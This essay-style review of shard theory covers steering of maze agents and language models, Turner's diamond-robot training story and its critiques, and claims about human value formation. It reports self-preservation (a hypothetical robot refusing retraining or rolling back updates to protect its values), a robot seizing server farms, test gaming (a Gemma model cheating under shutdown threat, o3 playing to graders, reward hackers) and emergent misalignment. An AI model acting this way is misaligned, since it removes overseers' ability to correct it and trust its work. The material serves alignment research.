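They also tested what information the channels carry. If the eleven channels affect the mouse only by encoding where the cheese is, then replacing their activations with those from a different maze with cheese in the same place should not change what the mouse does. Across 200 mazes, replacements from mazes with cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. Replacements from mazes with cheese in the same place changed it in 11 per cent. At these decision squares, the channels therefore contribute mostly, but not only, information about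 where the cheese is.

A less selective measure gave a weaker result. The team averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to where the cheese was in the other maze. But even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, replacing these channels changed the mouse's behavior more than replacing channels thought to be unrelated to cheese. Turner thought the quantitative results were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. He suspected that the team had happened to pick channels with a large influence on the network's output, and he gave more weight to the qualitative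 results.

### A belief about cheese or a desire for it

To pursue cheese, a network needs some representation of where the cheese is and a mechanism that turns it into movement toward the cheese. Channel 55 looks like the representation. An agent that avoided cheese would need one too, and the same edit would make it avoid the wrong place. Changing where the mouse goes by moving the signal therefore does not show that the edit changes the mouse's goal.

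The team's own explanations also support this. Grietzer explained the cheese vector in terms of what the network perceives. In the March post, the team described the eleven channels as inputs that pass the cheese's location to goal-directed circuits, and admitted that they did not deeply understand how the rest of the network used them. Yet they also called the channels "cheese subshards" in that post, and goal representations in the October paper. The definition of a subshard is loose enough to include detectors, since a circuit that triggers reaching for a lollipop has to include something that detects the lollipop. But if a detector counts as a subshard, altering a subshard separately need not alter a value.

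The edits do support a more modest claim, that the mouse's destination is to some extent separate from its skill at solving mazes. The team pointed out that the network might have used the cheese's position to locate the top-right corner, in which case false signals about cheese could have ruined its ability to navigate. Instead, the mouse often walked competently to the false target. One respondent to Turner's questionnaire had given such a separation only a 30 per cent chance.

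Turner's second vector might seem a better candidate for a motive. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when an open path led all the way into the corner. Turner therefore added such a path to a copy of a maze and subtracted the network's activations for the original from those for the copy. He had failed to find other vectors in January, and gave this attempt a 30 per cent chance of working. Adding the new vector drew the mouse to the corner even in some mazes where it had previously settled well below the corner. The team could also add this vector while applying the cheese vector, which made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner at the same time. Mini and colleagues suggested that the network tracks how high a priority the corner has, and that the vector raises this priority.

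But the top-right vector could also work by making the network register an open path that isn't there. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, which puzzled Turner. That result would be expected if the ordinary maze had no such path for the subtraction to hide, just as adding the cheese vector did little where the cheese was already visible. Vectors from small mazes also sometimes sent the mouse to the middle of large ones. The game places small mazes in the middle of the picture and surrounds them with walls, so the corner of a small maze appears near the centre of a large one. A signal tied to a place in the picture would explain this better than a general desire for corners.

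Researchers have a better chance of finding something like a motive in components closer to the network's output. A participant in ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, studied the last convolutional layer and found a channel whose activity pushed the mouse upward. In training, the cheese nearly always lay in that direction when the channel was highly active. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel often still pushed the mouse upward. Setting the channel to zero in 15×15 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent. The channel affects decisions in a way that suits the training mazes, which is close to what shard theory means by an influence on decisions. However, it pushes the mouse in a particular direction, which can lead toward the cheese or the corner depending on the maze.

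Unlike channel 55, which represents only where something is, some of the Sokoban network's channels represent upcoming moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that high activity at a square in one of these channels means the network will push a box on that square in a certain direction. Finding an intended push reveals part of the network's plan, but it does not explain why the network prefers one outcome to another.

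### From mazes to language models

After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner made a much broader guess, that techniques about as simple could deeply modify many alignment-relevant properties of a model without retraining it. He called this the algebraic value-editing conjecture. For example, one might run a language model on a prompt that invites a nice reply and another that invites a nasty one, subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a "niceness vector", and add that vector whenever the model runs.

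Turner recorded his confidence in three claims about the technique early in the project and revised it twice in March 2023:

| Claim | Early 2023 | 4 March | 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as an earlier, optimized edit that blinded a game agent to buzzsaws | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or modify a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

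He lowered the first and third figures because other vectors had failed in the maze. He raised them again after further results, including the top-right vector, and after learning of related work on language models. He warned that even if the third claim was true, the technique might not work well, deeply or reliably.

Turner nevertheless hoped to subtract a model's reasoning about deception, and to combine many vectors to choose among a vast number of configurations. If one could add or subtract each vector, strongly or weakly, or leave it out, ten vectors would give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. This assumes that the vectors don't interfere with each other, and Turner had seen only that two vectors didn't interfere in a maze.

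Later in 2023, Turner, Lisa Thiergart, Udell and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Their method, activation addition, takes a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and changes the activations h at a chosen layer to

h′ = h + c(h_Love − h_Hate)

where c sets the strength of the edit. This shifted the model's text toward the chosen sentiment or topic. In one test, the team added a vector for weddings and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On documents in which about 3 per cent of the words concerned weddings, perplexity fell to about 96 per cent of its usual value. On documents with no such words it barely changed, so the vector had not damaged the model's predictions about other subjects.

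*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), an expanded version of the GPT-2 paper, mainly steers the more recent LLaMA-3.1-8B. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of desired and undesired answers, which makes the vector depend less on the wording of any one pair. Turner co-authored the paper, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

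In 2024 Turner wrote that the conjecture seemed true and called it his most successful prediction. But his original confidence was only 60 per cent, and in early March 2023 he had thought the claim about language models more likely false than true. He has a stronger claim to credit for taking the possibility seriously when, as he recalled, many colleagues were incredulous. Whether the conjecture is true depends on what "deeply" means, because changing a model's mood or topic is much easier than removing deception.

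### Steering against prompting

It is easier to show that a vector changes a model's output than to show that it works better than prompting. Turner ran into this problem in later work at Google DeepMind, when he and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Google's language model, Gemini, more truthful. Early evidence suggested that contrastive activation addition, which had done well on Gemini 1.0, did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. They therefore used BiDPO, which trains a steering vector to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. BiDPO leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it is much more involved than contrastive activation addition, which gets its vector by subtracting one set of activations from another.

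They trained the vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4. On Google's second version of the model, the vector raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but the long prompt raised it to 95. The vector lost its advantage because the new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, not because the vector had become worse.

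The vector had also seemed to improve performance on a separate test for made-up answers, but the data had the correct answers reversed. A Google team that had preferred the steered model to one with written instructions changed its preference after the update. Turner and Kurzeja also came to think TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions were a poor measure of truthfulness, which makes even the successes hard to interpret.

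Turner described the result as "largely negative". He credited Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, who had been sceptical and had predicted the result better than Turner had. Turner wrote that the painful part of admitting this was losing a bet. He still thought steering had targeted uses and offered clues about how language models work.

Researchers outside Turner's group got a similar result when they compared steering with prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark for comparing ways to control a model's output, and used it on two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. Prompting beat every existing steering method, and fine-tuning came second. AxBench measures whether a model produces what someone asked for, so it does not settle whether steering could help with a model that understands an instruction but chooses to ignore it. Turner had that case in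 mind when he talked about subtracting deception.

An informal experiment with the smaller Gemma 2 model shows why that remains hard. The experimenter gave the model a coding task that it had already failed seven times, threatened it with shutdown, and left it a forbidden way to fake success. The model cheated about 26 per cent of the time. Steering it toward calm and confidence raised the rate to 44 per cent, while steering it the other way lowered the rate to 4 per cent. Steering had a large effect on a behaviour that matters for alignment, but someone who made the model calmer in the hope of making it more honest would have made it cheat more.

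Researchers were still working on side effects in 2026. In a September paper on dynamically scaled steering, listed on Apple's research page for *ExpertLens*, they object that most methods apply the same edit to every input, which degrades performance. Turner and Kurzeja had reached a similar conclusion about Gemini, whose reasoning on general-knowledge questions got worse under their vector. They remained excited about applying edits only where a model needs them.

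### Where the idea came from

In May 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that it had steered to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. In response, Turner claimed credit for recognizing early that such methods mattered. He complained that researchers too rarely cited the maze paper and the GPT-2 work, and asked them to cite both where appropriate.

A year earlier, when the team posted its GPT-2 results, a commenter had objected that many readers would be seeing this kind of arithmetic for the first time and would think it newer than it was. The commenter had partly misread the post, because confusing formatting hid most of the 14 related papers it cited. The team replied that it claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors found without an optimization process. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues had found vectors that made GPT-2 produce chosen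 sentences, and had called them steering vectors. Image researchers had been adding "smile vectors" to pictures of faces since 2016.

The March post says that work on "truth vectors" in language models inspired Turner to try the difference in activations that became the cheese vector, so the vector did not come directly from shard theory. Shard theory had more influence on what the team chose to edit. They expected to find separate circuits behind the mouse's conflicting goals, so they had reason to look for a part of the network that affected only cheese-seeking, and to keep looking after the cheese vector worked.

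But researchers could find such edits without expecting shards. Before the maze project, Jacob Hilton and colleagues had blinded another game-playing agent to particular objects with small edits. A network with one fixed goal and a single planner would also need to represent the cheese's location, and a false signal in that representation could misdirect it just as easily.

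## The plan to give an AI a chosen value through its rewards

In 2022 Turner hoped that designers could choose a network's goals before they formed, whereas activation steering changes a network whose goals have already formed. If rewards produce values according to consistent rules, someone who understood those rules could choose which actions to reward, in which situations and in what order, and predict what the trained agent would care about. This is Chan's seventh thesis, and his eighth, about goal misgeneralization, depends on it.

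Turner worked through one case in October 2022, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about training a robot to care about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid deciding what a good future looks like. The training would succeed if the AI acquired and made a great many real diamonds, even if it killed everyone in the process. He was not aiming for a diamond maximizer, an agent that cares about nothing else, which he thought would be unnatural and extremely hard to produce. He expected many of his details to be wrong, but thought some version of the story would work using only ordinary techniques.

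### From seeing a diamond to planning for more

The robot starts with a large network pretrained to predict images, text and other data. Turner assumed that this pretraining gives it roughly the human concept of a diamond. The robot then learns to move by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. The trainers then apply reinforcement learning, using a policy gradient method. They never reset the world, so the robot keeps its memories from one task to the next.

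At first the trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond it can see. This alone could teach it to approach gems, shiny things or any object, so they also penalize it for approaching a sapphire, a group of five chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 such trials. "Diamond" should separate the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones better than any other concept the network already uses. He therefore expected the updates to connect that concept to the robot's existing ability to walk up to things, which would form a simple diamond-shard.

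Turner wanted this to happen early, while the robot knows nothing about its training and can't plan far ahead. A more sophisticated robot might care about shiny objects in general but approach only diamonds during training to avoid correction. He also thought nobody would need to define a diamond exactly, because the shard would use the robot's own concept of a diamond. It would steer the robot toward typical diamonds, however the robot classifies borderline cases.

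The tasks then become harder, from walking to simulated chess to real-world mazes, and each ends with a diamond and a reward. Each task strengthens the skills it uses, but all of them strengthen the diamond-shard. The earlier three-task example showed how large this advantage can be, but there the feature common to all the tasks was a thought of reward. In Turner's story, diamonds and reward are both common to all the tasks, so that alone can't explain why the robot would come to care more about diamonds than about reward.

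Turner's explanation was that the diamond-shard gets a head start. The update rule for the trash-collecting agent shows how this could work. Let the first feature now be a diamond in view, with α and A still at 1. If only the diamond is active during the first ten rewarded actions, its weight rises to about 2.26. A thought of reward that first becomes active on the eleventh then gains

1 − σ(2.26) ≈ 0.09

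It would have gained 0.50 on the first action. The agent already acts reliably because of the diamond, so the update has little left to reinforce. For this kind of reason, Turner expected the robot to develop only a weak shard for reward. But the robot starts from a pretrained network, which may well include the concept of reward. Turner later withdrew a similar argument about language models because of what they learn in pretraining.

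The trainers also offer the robot gambles. It can take two diamonds for certain, or a 50 per cent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. They reward the gamble and penalize the safe choice, so that the robot acts more like an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible. Turner acknowledged that this might also make it care more about reward.

By then the robot can plan, and subshards that get diamonds more aggressively receive more reinforcement. The diamond-shard learns to use the robot's general planning ability, favouring changes to a plan that the world model predicts will lead to more diamonds. In Turner's story, this leads the robot to take over server farms, although nobody rewarded it for that.

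### Why the robot would protect its values

Throughout, the robot also keeps learning to predict what will happen next, including its own actions. Turner compared it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If this person imagines walking past the bag on the way out, but doesn't know that seeing it will make them hungry, they will wrongly predict leaving without eating any. To predict its own actions well, the robot has to learn which situations activate its shards and how further training will change them.

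As with the reward button, a robot that mainly wants diamonds would then refuse any training that it expected to make it care about power instead, because that change would leave it with fewer diamonds. Unlike people, the robot can also test an update on a copy of itself, go back to an earlier version if its values have drifted, or briefly set its own learning rate to zero.

Besides the diamond-shard, Turner expected the robot to have shards for power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval. He also expected several diamond subshards that would sometimes conflict. For example, the subshard for looking at diamonds might make the robot go to see some nearby ones and miss a chance to acquire 100 others. Getting the 100 first and looking afterwards would better satisfy both that subshard and the one for acquiring diamonds. Turner thought the robot would notice such losses and rewrite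 itself until its shards had agreed on one stable utility function. He called this agreement a values handshake. He expected diamonds to have a large share in the utility function because the diamond subshards would be the strongest.

Turner's open questions included whether shard theory was broadly right, whether the diamond-shard would survive this process, and what would happen to the robot's values when its picture of itself changed. For example, a robot that wants to be near diamonds might discover that it is a program spread over a server farm, and it is unclear what "near" would mean to it then. Turner considered these normal research problems and thought researchers could study the early stages in existing networks.

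### Wentworth's fake diamonds

Wentworth thought most of the story was basically right, but he saw a fatal flaw in its assumption that the trainers make no mistakes. If they sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, a shard for things that look like diamonds earns reward whenever the diamond-shard does, and also sometimes when the diamond-shard doesn't. Wentworth expected this shard to become stronger than the diamond-shard and to win when the two conflicted. He mentioned a real system, trained on human feedback, that had learned to hold a grabber in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.

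Pope and Turner doubted that this was fatal. Pope expected the robot to acquire many shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. It might prefer cut and polished stones, for example, because people tend to think of diamonds that way. Turner asked what would go wrong, beyond a mild preference for cut gems, if the trainers rewarded 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems and 90 per cent of approaches to uncut ones. Wentworth answered that these trainers only fail to reward some good behaviour, which is rarely dangerous, and that the danger comes from rewarding bad behaviour.

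Turner said he was a little more worried after this, but he still expected the diamond-shard to be stronger, because many later rewards would come from tasks where fooling a human observer wouldn't matter, such as video games about collecting diamonds. He was unsure how much a few errors would affect each shard's strength, but guessed that the effect was roughly proportional to the share of errors. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the number of bits it predicts correctly about when reward will come.

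The difference between these guesses is enormous. Suppose that 1,000 rewarded approaches include 10 to convincing fakes, so that the lookalike-shard fits 1,000 rewards and the diamond-shard fits 990. If strength is proportional to the number of rewards, the lookalike-shard gets

1,000 / (1,000 + 990) ≈ 50.3%

of their combined weight. If each of the ten extra rewards doubles its weight relative to the diamond-shard, it ends up 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as strong, and gets 99.9 per cent. Neither of them derived his guess or tested it. Wentworth later said that his objection didn't depend on the exponential form, since several other conditions would also favour a shard that matches the reward more closely.

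Turner also argued that a shard doesn't have to be accurate in every case. He imagined that the robot's diamond concept, by some quirk, responds strongly to plans that would produce diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. The robot would have no reason to look for such a plan, because it could foresee that the plan wouldn't produce diamonds. This is a good answer for quirks in a robot that wants real diamonds, but it doesn't help with a robot that has learned to want lookalikes, which would count a convincing fake as a success.

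One commenter pointed out that the outcome depends on whether the robot commits itself to diamonds before it finds the trainers' blind spots. If it does, it can refuse to exploit them, to keep its values from changing. If it finds the blind spots first, each fake diamond it collects strengthens the lookalike-shard. Another participant accepted this reasoning but expected a robot to learn the pattern in the trainers' mistakes long before it could control its own reinforcement.

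Wentworth also noticed that the training never rewards the robot for making diamonds, so it might learn only to want to be near them, or even to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner agreed that trainers could add a reward for making them, but thought the robot would probably start making them anyway. He noted that he would like people to build Dyson swarms, vast numbers of solar collectors around a star, though nobody had ever rewarded him for building one.

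### Soares on reflection

Nate Soares of MIRI, the research institute that had posed the original diamond problem, replied a week after Turner's post in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He doubted that the training would produce general intelligence. If every task was about diamonds, he argued, the robot would never really learn to think. If the tasks did require thought, the rewards would also strengthen goals connected with thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his tasks, such as chess, did require thought, and that he had always expected the robot to acquire other goals too.

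Soares was more worried about what happens when the robot reflects on its values. He gave the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but the unease may be what survives reflection. Similarly, a diamond-shard that controls almost everything the robot does in training might lose its influence once the robot begins to resolve its inner conflicts.

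Turner answered with his self-protection argument that a robot which makes decisions mainly by how many diamonds they lead to would not adopt a utility function that leads to fewer. That follows, but it assumes that diamonds still matter most to the robot while it is reflecting, which Soares doubted. Turner thought the example of the rival group showed that a shard can lose out when it directly conflicts with other powerful shards, not that any value might disappear for reasons nobody could understand. Still, he called Soares's concern "a live and legit worry".

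Another commenter suggested that reflection might change the balance of power among shards, because the shards closest to the robot's planning, such as one for doing science or gaining power, might have the most influence on its final values. The others would be more like the commenter's own urge to eat ice cream when it is in sight, which the commenter planned around and didn't regard as a moral value. If this is right, a diamond-shard has to influence the robot's thinking about itself as well as its movements. Someone else proposed training the robot during reflection too, by rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But this could reward the robot for saying that it values diamonds whether or not it does.

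Soares also objected that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked for an AI that definitely optimizes for diamonds because building one would show how, in general, to aim a mind at a chosen target. Turner said he had never claimed to solve that problem and thought MIRI had chosen it badly. His point was that people might not need a new alignment technique, and he was not offering one.

### Steiner's free parameters

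Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, made a different complaint in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, published in January 2023. He considered a version of the plan in which trainers reward an AI for good behaviour toward people instead of for approaching diamonds, and argued that it depends on many choices that nobody knows how to make. If the training environments are too simple, the AI can do well without learning anything about people. If they are too hard, it may learn habits that work better than nothing but aren't what the trainers intended. Steiner compared this to teaching someone chess by having them play a top chess program repeatedly and rewarding them for each piece they capture. They would learn to win pieces in the short term but would keep losing games.

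The trainers also have to choose whose interests the AI should serve, over what period, and how to reward it when those interests conflict. They have to get the AI to begin reflecting on its values at the right time, too. If it begins too early, it may lock in simple goals that nobody wanted, and if it begins too late, it may already have learned to exploit the reward.

Turner replied that he had raised many of these questions himself. He thought value formation might be robust enough for the obvious choices to work, even if nobody yet had good reason to be confident that it was. Steiner asked how anyone would find out. He also argued that a process is robust only to some range of choices, and people who misunderstand the problem may choose outside that range. If a plan involves ten independent choices and people have an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, their chance of getting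 all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

Another reader, a self-described big fan of the shard approach, thought Steiner was asking for too much precision. He believed almost any set of human-friendly values would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and developers could work out the details as they went. This makes the target much larger, but it also gives up much of Chan's seventh thesis, because a designer who only needs *some* friendly values to appear doesn't have to predict which ones will.

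Steiner and Turner agreed about what to do next. Steiner proposed varying how agents are trained in Atari games and simulated robotics, and building models that predict how the agents will behave after training. Turner said he had suggested much the same thing in July 2022.

### How shards become an agent

The diamond story begins with a habit of walking toward diamonds and ends with a robot that has one stable utility function. Richard Ngo thought the most interesting question about this change was how collections of shards give rise to rational agents, and that shard theory had avoided it. According to the 2022 posts, most shards are not agents themselves. Ngo wanted an account of the whole range between a habit and an agent, in which simple parts combine into more goal-directed ones. For example, someone's habits of caring about other people might combine into a utilitarian goal of increasing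 everyone's welfare. He noted that the idea of a mind composed of simpler agents was old, and that Marvin Minsky had described intelligence this way in *Society of Mind*.

Another commenter thought shard theory improved on treating AIs as either collections of habits or perfectly rational agents, but saw the same gap between the two. The theory starts with shards like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and later has shards that negotiate with one another, without explaining how the first kind becomes the second. A shard that can negotiate must also already be something like a small agent, so the problem of explaining agency recurs inside each shard.

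Turner said he had not ignored the question, and cited the diamond story as one place he had discussed it. But he agreed that there was "a substantial gap". He had been trying to write pseudocode, an outline of a program in ordinary language, for how an agent made of shards would plan and reflect. He also wanted a mathematical theory of coalitions of values. His published account of the handshake shows why an agent would benefit from settling its inner conflicts. But many settlements could make every shard better off, and the account doesn't explain which one the robot would choose or how much influence each shard would have on the choice.

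This gap makes Chan's fifth thesis, that strategic shards will take control, hard to interpret. A reader asked in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* whether shard theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage. The reader had expected one strategic shard to take control eventually, and had considered this a criticism of the theory until they found it among Chan's theses. If one shard does take control, a theory of many context-dependent influences describes the agent's development better than its final behavior. In the diamond story, several shards contribute to the final utility function, but Turner had no general rule for predicting which ones would.

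Another difficulty is that Turner's story relies on Chan's sixth thesis, that final values depend heavily on the path of training. The diamond-shard's early lead is supposed to protect it from its rivals, but one commenter doubted that the lead would last in very large networks. As networks grow, each update changes them less, and training may strengthen every feature that predicts reward instead of building on the one that developed first. The commenter was unsure about this and suggested that more training data might restore the effect.

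Turner cited some evidence that the path of learning is predictable. Researchers had found that image classifiers with different designs learn to classify the same examples in much the same order. This gave him hope that experiments on small networks could help explain the early training of large ones. But learning to classify images in a similar order is different from acquiring similar goals. The maze experiment offered weak evidence at best on this point, since its 15 networks differed in where the cheese appeared during training, and nobody varied the order of the mazes.

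### From robots to language models

By the time of his retrospective, Turner had lost some of his interest in forecasting shards because he no longer expected policy networks to be intrinsically agentic (to pursue goals of their own). He thought the most important AIs would be language models combined with tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model act over many steps), and that the model itself would be more like a tool.

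In the diamond story, he warned that language modelling was a more probable route to general AI than the training the story describes, though he later admitted that he had not understood language models deeply in 2022. In his retrospective, he changed his view of whether systems built through language modelling would have the kind of values that shard theory was supposed to predict.

Turner was right about the form AI agents would take. The agents of 2026 are mostly language models that use tools inside a program that keeps them working on a task. It is much less clear that the models themselves are only tools. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, so how persistently a model pursues an aim depends on its weights as well as the surrounding software. The late checkpoints of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they believed a grader wanted, and this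 tendency grew during reinforcement learning. That doesn't make o3 an agent with stable goals like the diamond robot's, but training did give it a tendency worth predicting. This makes the question Turner had become less interested in more relevant again.

According to an answer to the reader's question about chain-of-thought agents, shard theory describes today's language models fairly well, since they don't single-mindedly maximize anything, but may stop describing them once they become intelligent enough to reflect on and reorganize their goals. This kind of reflection is the part of the diamond story that Turner had worked out least.

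### Experiments on language models

Language models make it easier to test a weaker claim, that training conditions shape a model's later behavior in ways that the reward or the correct answer doesn't specify. Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues tested something like this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They instructed a model to cheat on its tasks, discarded every answer in which it cheated, and trained it on the remaining honest answers with the instruction removed. The model cheated more after this training. Azarbal and colleagues traced the effect to the reasoning before the answers, which still discussed cheating even though the answers were honest.

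The result resembles Turner's pizza example from 2022, in which the same reward has different effects depending on what the person was thinking about. It is also a problem for a simple version of the diamond plan. The trainers in that plan watch whether the robot approaches the right object, so every approach they reward could be one the robot made for the wrong reason.

The same group then used this effect to improve behaviour, in a method called recontextualization. They generated answers using a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model as if it had given those answers to a prompt that allowed misbehaviour. The models became less likely to learn several kinds of misbehaviour that the training signal mistakenly favoured, including lying to users and writing code specially to pass incorrect tests. This gives some support to the idea behind Chan's eighth thesis, since the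 researchers improved the models' conduct without correcting the reward. However, they were discouraging kinds of misbehaviour they already knew about, which is much easier than foreseeing everything a model will come to value.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect on unrelated questions disappeared.

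This was supervised training on examples, not reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test what a schedule of rewards does. It does show that the context of an action can matter more than the action itself, which fits Pope and Turner's view of learning. But a change this broad doesn't fit well with the theory's prediction that a habit will be strongest in situations like those that formed it, because questions about philosophy or dinner guests are not much like requests for code. A plausible explanation is that the training strengthened something the model had already learned in pretraining, such as the character of a malicious assistant, which is active in many situations. However, someone would have to identify such characters before training to predict which one a given set of examples will strengthen.

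Before publishing, Betley and colleagues also asked other researchers to judge how surprising various possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Udell had wanted shard theory to predict specific values before training, but here people who knew the field well did not foresee even the general direction of the change.

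## The claims about how human values form

Shard theory began as an account of human values, and that account provides much of the support for its claims about AI. Pope and Turner's September 2022 statement describes how a brain comes to value things, based on three assumptions from neuroscience that they considered fairly mainstream.

### Three assumptions about the brain

They assumed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out more or less random at small scales. Genes lay out the large regions and the main connections between them, but the fine wiring within a region holds very little knowledge at birth. They also assumed that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense or think next and correcting its errors, much as a language model does in pretraining. Finally, they assumed that the brain learns by reinforcement, using innate reward circuits in the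 brainstem and midbrain.

If the cortex starts out random, people have to learn values such as fondness for a particular sister. Prediction gives them a model of the world that includes her. Pope and Turner inferred that babies have no recognizable values until they have at least a rough model. Reinforcement then connects the learned concepts to decisions. Because it strengthens whatever was active when reward arrived, the values it produces should depend on context, as the juice-shard does.

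The assumptions make shards likely but don't prove that all human values are shards, since other processes could act on a brain that learns this way. Pope mentioned a few such processes in his AXRP interview, including a probable innate tendency in infants to look at faces.

Pope and Turner used the theory to explain some familiar, odd behaviour. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On their account, people have mostly earned rewards for helping children face to face, so the relevant shard is most active when the child is in sight. They also used the theory to explain why some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. A person whose sweet-shard is strongest when sweets are in view has a reason to stay out of the aisle, whereas an agent with a fixed ranking of sweets, health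 and leisure would simply decide whether to buy sweets.

### Whether genes can point to a learned concept

Turner had argued in July 2022, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, that genes can't directly specify values about learned concepts. He compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer doesn't know which parts of the network will come to represent trees, so they can't write a program that finds those parts and attaches a reward. Similarly, a person's idea of death could form in different neurons in different people, so Turner inferred that genes can't specify a circuit that is active exactly when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner. Genes can specify circuits for signals that arrive at a fixed place. For example, the cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable locations,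 so a crude detector for cute faces could be innate and trigger reward.

Turner cited people born blind to argue against the possibility that learned concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Their brains develop a very different layout, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet they care about other people. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at less than 4 per cent.

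Readers suggested several other ways. Genes could encode a few compressed examples of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect to whichever neurons responded most strongly to those examples. A crude innate detector could also train a better one, as in imprinting. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, normally its mother, and then learns to recognize her in detail. This can fail, because a gosling that sees a person first may follow the person.

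Another commenter pointed out that animals were regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before they had complex brains. Evolution could therefore have set the brain's goals using signals from the body, leaving the brain to learn which objects affect those signals. Turner thought this sounded right but didn't see how it made love of family any easier to specify.

All of these routes involve learning, so they are compatible with a narrow reading of Turner's claim. One reader complained that some people might call a method roundabout while others call it direct specification. The label matters less than it seems, because if innate machinery can find the learned concept of a mother and attach value to it, evolution has determined what the child values, even though the child had to learn the concept.

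Pope described a case of this on AXRP. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated. When they then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer. All their experience of the sprayer had been unpleasant, so a shard formed by that experience should have kept them away. Pope followed an explanation by Byrnes, in which genes specify a predictor for the taste of salt. The predictor learns which things bring salt, and an innate rule makes those things attractive when the body needs salt.

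Pope did not think this was very different from reinforcement learning. He compared it to training a language model on text labelled as good or bad, after which a user can ask for either kind. But the rats wanted something that had never rewarded them, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of a shard as a product of past reinforcement. A reader had raised the same experiment in 2022, along with mothers who start grooming their young as soon as they give birth. The reply conceded that a version of the theory with only reinforcement and prediction "loses points" on both.

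Turner has repeatedly revised his estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. A conversation with Ngo led him to raise it to about 8 per cent. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of an argument from the 1950s against explaining behaviour by calling it innate. One example was the pecking of chicks, which had seemed innate until earlier research traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

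On 21 October 2024 Turner raised the probability he gave the alternative tenfold, to 30 per cent. His reason was gradient routing, a training method that can confine what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. If genes could similarly confine most of what a child learns about people to one patch of cortex, they could attach rewards there. Turner said this seemed possible, but it wasn't clear that genes do it. He still thought his original claim was more likely true than false.

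### People as evidence about AI

In the interview, Pope said one reason to study how people form values is that anyone who wants an AI to respect human values should know what they are. He said having values consists partly in which plans come to mind. When asked to imagine someone's mother being rescued from a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The other part, he said, is comparing plans and preferring some to others.

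His more ambitious reason was that an AI should acquire its values by the same kind of process as people do, which was the point of his comparison with copying a painting. This requires AI training to resemble human learning, and Pope thought it largely did, because both rely mostly on prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to direct how the learner uses what it knows. He cited studies in which researchers used a language model's internal activity to predict recordings of people's brains as they processed the same text. A linear mapping was enough, and in some studies it predicted the recordings as well as the noise in them allowed.

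He also argued that human values are robust to large changes in the learner. Blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, despite very different sensory experience. He said that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth behave much like everyone else. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared for either condition.

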